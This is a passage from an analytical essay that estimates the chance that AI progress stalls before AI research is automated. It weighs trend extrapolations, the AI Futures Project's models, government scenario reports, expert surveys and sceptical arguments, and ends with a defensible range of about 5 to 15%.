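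It is also unclear whether a year of AI progress carries the same risk of stopping as a year of progress in bridges or tractors. At the latest pace, the time horizon will double ten times in three years, while ten doublings took 20 years under Moore's law. If trends end because engineers use up the available improvements, AI may face 20 years' worth of risk in three years. The chance of a stop would then be 1 − e^(−0.039 × 20), or 54%. If trends end because of wars, recessions or changes in what customers want, only calendar time matters and the figure stays at 11%.

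AI's record so far slightly favours the view that the risk of a trend ending depends on calendar time rather than the number of doublings. If each doubling carries a risk of about 7.8%, a trend would survive 16 doublings less than 30% of the time. If the risk depends on calendar time, it would survive seven years 76% of the time. The record therefore favours calendar time by between two and three to one. This ratio overstates the evidence, because few people would be asking about the trend in time horizons if it had stopped in 2021.

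### Forecasts built from inputs

Forecasters who model compute, labour and algorithms can use information that the two formulas leave out. The AI Futures Project does this with a model of AI research and checks the result against simpler extrapolations. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

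| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

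Several of these methods rely on the same few months of data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest date, February, is also the least robust. Lifland and colleagues read METR's assessment as showing that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They got the February date by keeping only the few runs in which it happened, and AI research naturally accelerates very quickly in those runs. A result this surprising could also mean that the estimate of 1.7 is too high or that the model has the wrong structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusion.

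Kokotajlo and colleagues have changed their forecasts quickly before. In April 2026, they reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

Other models give later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It appeared in February, before the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. It criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too much on one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that parameter can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In August Lifland and colleagues accepted that this was a serious weakness of forecasting from time horizons, and began to rely more on coding uplift.

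Even forecasters who expect automation soon have assumed that some inputs will grow more slowly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They expected slower growth in training compute and human labour to reduce the pace further, before counting any help from AI.

A straight-line extrapolation cannot predict a stall, however, because it assumes that the trend will continue. These dates are best read as forecasts of when automated AI research will arrive if nothing stops progress first. Estimating the probability of a stall requires other evidence.

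### What governments and institutes publish

Government scenarios mostly avoid giving a probability for a stall. In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which describes four scenarios: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 can do many tasks that take a person hours, but remains unreliable and needs a lot of help. In Progress Continues, it can do many professional tasks that take a person a month.

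Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios and conclude only that the evidence cannot rule any of them out. The nine experts they interviewed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had expectations for 2030 that mostly matched the two middle scenarios, though some also considered a stall plausible. "Plausible" could mean 5% or 40%, so it is little help to a planner who has to divide a budget between the scenarios.

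The OECD paper uses information up to October 2025, and part of its stall scenario is already out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which adopts the OECD's scenarios, describes gains from existing methods reaching fundamental limits after 2025, and compares this to passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960. But in the year after the OECD's cut-off date, METR's time horizon rose from a few hours to about a working week. A later stall is still possible, and Hobbs and colleagues mention rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

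*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), released in June by the UK's Government Office for Science, divides five scenarios into three groups, in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. None of the five is a stall. In the two slowest, AI still outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. Estimating the scenarios' likelihood was outside the report's scope, but one of its key findings is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". That amounts to a judgement that a lasting stall is unlikely.

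*Preparing for the Age of AI*, from Germany's appliedAI Institute, gives a 5% chance of a plateau within 36 months, a 50% chance of progress at roughly the recent pace and a 45% chance of faster progress. Spread evenly over the three years, the 5% is about 1.7% a year, less than half the rate in the AI Impacts data.

The three options are supposed to cover every possibility, but they leave no obvious place for an ordinary slowdown. In a plateau, capabilities improve "only marginally", and in the middle option they improve about as fast as in recent years. Progress at half its present speed would fit neither description. The institute also calls the plateau the generally accepted lower bound on progress. The 5% is therefore best read as an informed opinion, not a calculation, that a stall is unlikely, and it was formed before METR's November findings.

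### Expert panels

The highest probabilities come from surveys. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups between October 2025 and February 2026 how much AI would progress by the end of 2030. Economists gave the slowest of three scenarios an average probability of 38.6%, superforecasters 45.0% and the general public 40.8%. AI experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 16.5% to 60%.

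These figures are upper limits on the odds of a stall, because a respondent who expected one would have had to choose the "slow" scenario. Even in that scenario, AI can handle half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and unload dishwashers in some homes, all as cheaply and reliably as people do. That is well beyond what AI could do when the survey began. These groups therefore put the chance of a stall somewhere below about 40%.

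*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that an earlier version of the question had another problem. Panel members predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the institute reported those shares as probabilities. The two can differ a lot. Even someone certain that AI will end up on the border between slow and moderate progress would predict an even split between those scenarios.

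Question wording, the selection of respondents and anchoring on earlier numbers can also distort any panel's forecasts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The paper notes that surveys have moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, but leaves open whether experts are learning from evidence or continuing an old habit of placing it 15 to 25 years away.

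Recent panels have underestimated short-term AI progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd found that most forecasts of the past 18 months also underestimated progress, though forecasters have since adjusted.

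The panels' written reasons are more useful for estimating the probability of a stall than their average forecasts. An investment collapse would be one of the quickest ways for a stall to begin. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters attribute high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expect better AI agents to bring in enough revenue to justify the spending.

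### The sceptical case

Sceptics question whether extrapolation can support confident forecasts. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt that it can or will. They argue that the disagreement comes less from technical knowledge than from assumptions about history. These concern whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run.

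The last of these bears directly on a stall. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve and then levels off, but argues that a steeper curve always replaces it, so that technology as a whole grows exponentially without interruption. Fisher and Severini trace the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Even after a long series of successors, the next one may arrive late, as it did for disk drives.

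Fisher and Severini distinguish strong transformationalists, who consider the outcome inevitable, from weak ones, who consider it probable. Their criticism works well against strong transformationalists, who have to establish that trends will continue and that the necessary technology is possible, because history cannot guarantee either. The criticism has much less force against a forecaster who gives a stall a 10% or 20% probability, because that forecaster has already accepted that the trend may end.

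Alexander instead puts the burden of proof on those who expect AI to stop short of some level, asking them for a model of why it would. Both demands are reasonable in an argument between people who are certain. But a forecast has to assign probability to both outcomes, so neither side can justify giving the other's view a low probability merely by placing the burden of proof on it.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, published on 22 November, Tadepalli (2026) makes a more technical case against fast timelines. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research, and that AI could become superhuman at that and still lack the data to master other fields. Tadepalli also doubts how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers. Treating a sevenfold speedup as equivalent to having 7², or 49, times as many researchers implies that, if Anthropic's researchers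 had that speedup, the company would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best models.

When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep current models rather than return to GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, current models make them only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. This comparison understates AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less than Anthropic's. Still, people probably answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when asked how many times faster they feel.

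If Tadepalli is right, automated AI research will arrive later than the AI Futures Project expects, but the argument doesn't imply that progress will stall. It affects the probability of a stall only indirectly, because a later arrival leaves more time for something to go wrong.

### How a stall changes the date

A forecaster can combine a chance of a stall with a forecast that ignores stalls. Let F(t) be the chance that automated AI research has arrived by date t if progress never stalls, and let p be the chance that a stall comes first and lasts a long time. The overall chance of arrival by date t is then

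(1 − p) · F(t)

The median is the date when this reaches 0.5, so

F(t) = 0.5/(1 − p)

With p at 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.625, so the new median is the date by which the no-stall forecast gives a 62.5% chance. With p at 0.5, it is 1, so the median moves to the end of the no-stall forecast. If that forecast has no latest possible date, there is no median until the stall ends.

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey is an example, although it asked about AGI, meaning roughly an AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If p is the other 20%, the overall median is the 62.5% point of that conditional forecast, halfway between 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. The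 institute's headline date is 2050 because it leaves out the 20%. The date with a 25% overall chance moves less, from 2039 to about 2042.

The next table applies the formula to an invented forecast for automated AI research. Without a stall, it has an even chance of arriving within 18 months and a fairly long tail of later dates. (The logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.9.)

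| Chance that a stall comes first | Months until a 50% chance | Months until a 75% chance | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 33 | 78% |
| 10% | 20 | 43 | 70% |
| 20% | 24 | 72 | 62% |
| 30% | 30 | After the stall | 55% |
| 50% | After the stall | After the stall | 39% |

A forecast that reports only the median leaves out most of the effect of a possible stall. A 20% chance of a stall delays the median by only six months, but it delays the date by which arrival is 75% likely by more than three years. If the stall lasted 21 years, like the average plateau in the AI Impacts data, that 20% chance would add about four years to the average waiting time.

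The tail also matters more for decisions. Few plans depend on whether automated AI research arrives in June or December 2028, but a data-centre loan, a safety programme or a new law may depend on whether it arrives in 2028 or 2045. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns equally against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if events take longer.

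Only stalls that come before automated AI research can delay it. If companies automated their research in 2029 and AI capabilities levelled off in 2031, the stall would limit later progress but would not delay automation. The chance that a stall comes first, p, therefore depends on how far away the milestone is. At a stall rate of 3.9% a year, p is 6% for a milestone 18 months away and 32% for one ten years away.

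The formula is slightly too simple because it removes the same share of probability from every date. A stall is more likely to have begun before a late date than before an early one, so a more careful calculation would remove less probability from early dates and more from late ones, which would lengthen the tail. Most forecasts already have a long tail, partly because growth in compute and human labour is expected to slow, as the AI Futures Project explains.

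### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is a 5% to 15% chance, with a central figure of about 10%, that AI progress stalls by the end of 2029, before AI research is automated. This excludes a deliberate pause by companies or governments.

The AI Impacts data give an 11% chance of a stall, and allowing for AI's seven years of progress lowers that to about 8%. AI also lacks the best warning sign from earlier stalls, which was a method near its physical limit with a replacement still years away. Training text may run short around 2028, but training models to reason already works. In March 2025 Todd named four sources of AI progress, including larger training runs and longer reasoning, and all four have kept working so far.

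Two considerations keep the estimate from being lower. AI is going through doublings much faster than past technologies did, which could matter a great deal if exponentials end after a certain number of doublings rather than a certain number of years. Progress also depends on growth in spending, which probably cannot continue at its present rate until 2030. Slower growth in spending would mostly cause a slowdown, but frozen budgets could bring progress close to a stall. If AI investment has a 20% chance of collapsing by the end of 2029, and one collapse in three leads to a stall, investment collapse alone adds about 7 percentage points to the probability of a stall. Both inputs are guesses, and doubling either would move the total towards the top of the range.

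An ordinary slowdown is much more likely, perhaps 30% to 40% over the same period. The figure is not higher because AI's contribution to research may offset slower growth in spending.

The range depends on the three-year window. Someone who thinks automated AI research is nine years away even without a stall should apply the same risk to each three-year period, which gives a total of 14% to 39%. Anyone forecasting dates should also add the chance of a deliberate pause, which would delay automated research just as a technical stall would. Lifland and colleagues are among those calling for a pause.

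A long gap between improvements should raise the estimate sharply. Suppose that for twelve months no new model does better on long tasks than the best existing one. Had the trend continued, time horizons would have risen about tenfold, far more than METR's measurement error. If such a gap occurs in 90% of stalls but only 5% of continuing trends, a 10% estimate becomes

(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

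Financial news could give an earlier warning. Cuts in planned spending at several of the largest AI companies, or failed attempts to borrow for data centres, would justify raising the probability of a stall above 15% even while models were still improving. So would two or three generations of models that cost far more to train but were no better at open-ended research.

Clear progress on open-ended research should lower the estimated probability of a stall, because it would ease the most plausible technical bottleneck and bring the milestone closer. Another ordinary year of progress should barely change it: in the formula that combines Lindy's Law with the plateau data, one more year without a stall lowers the three-year risk from 8.3% to 8.1%.
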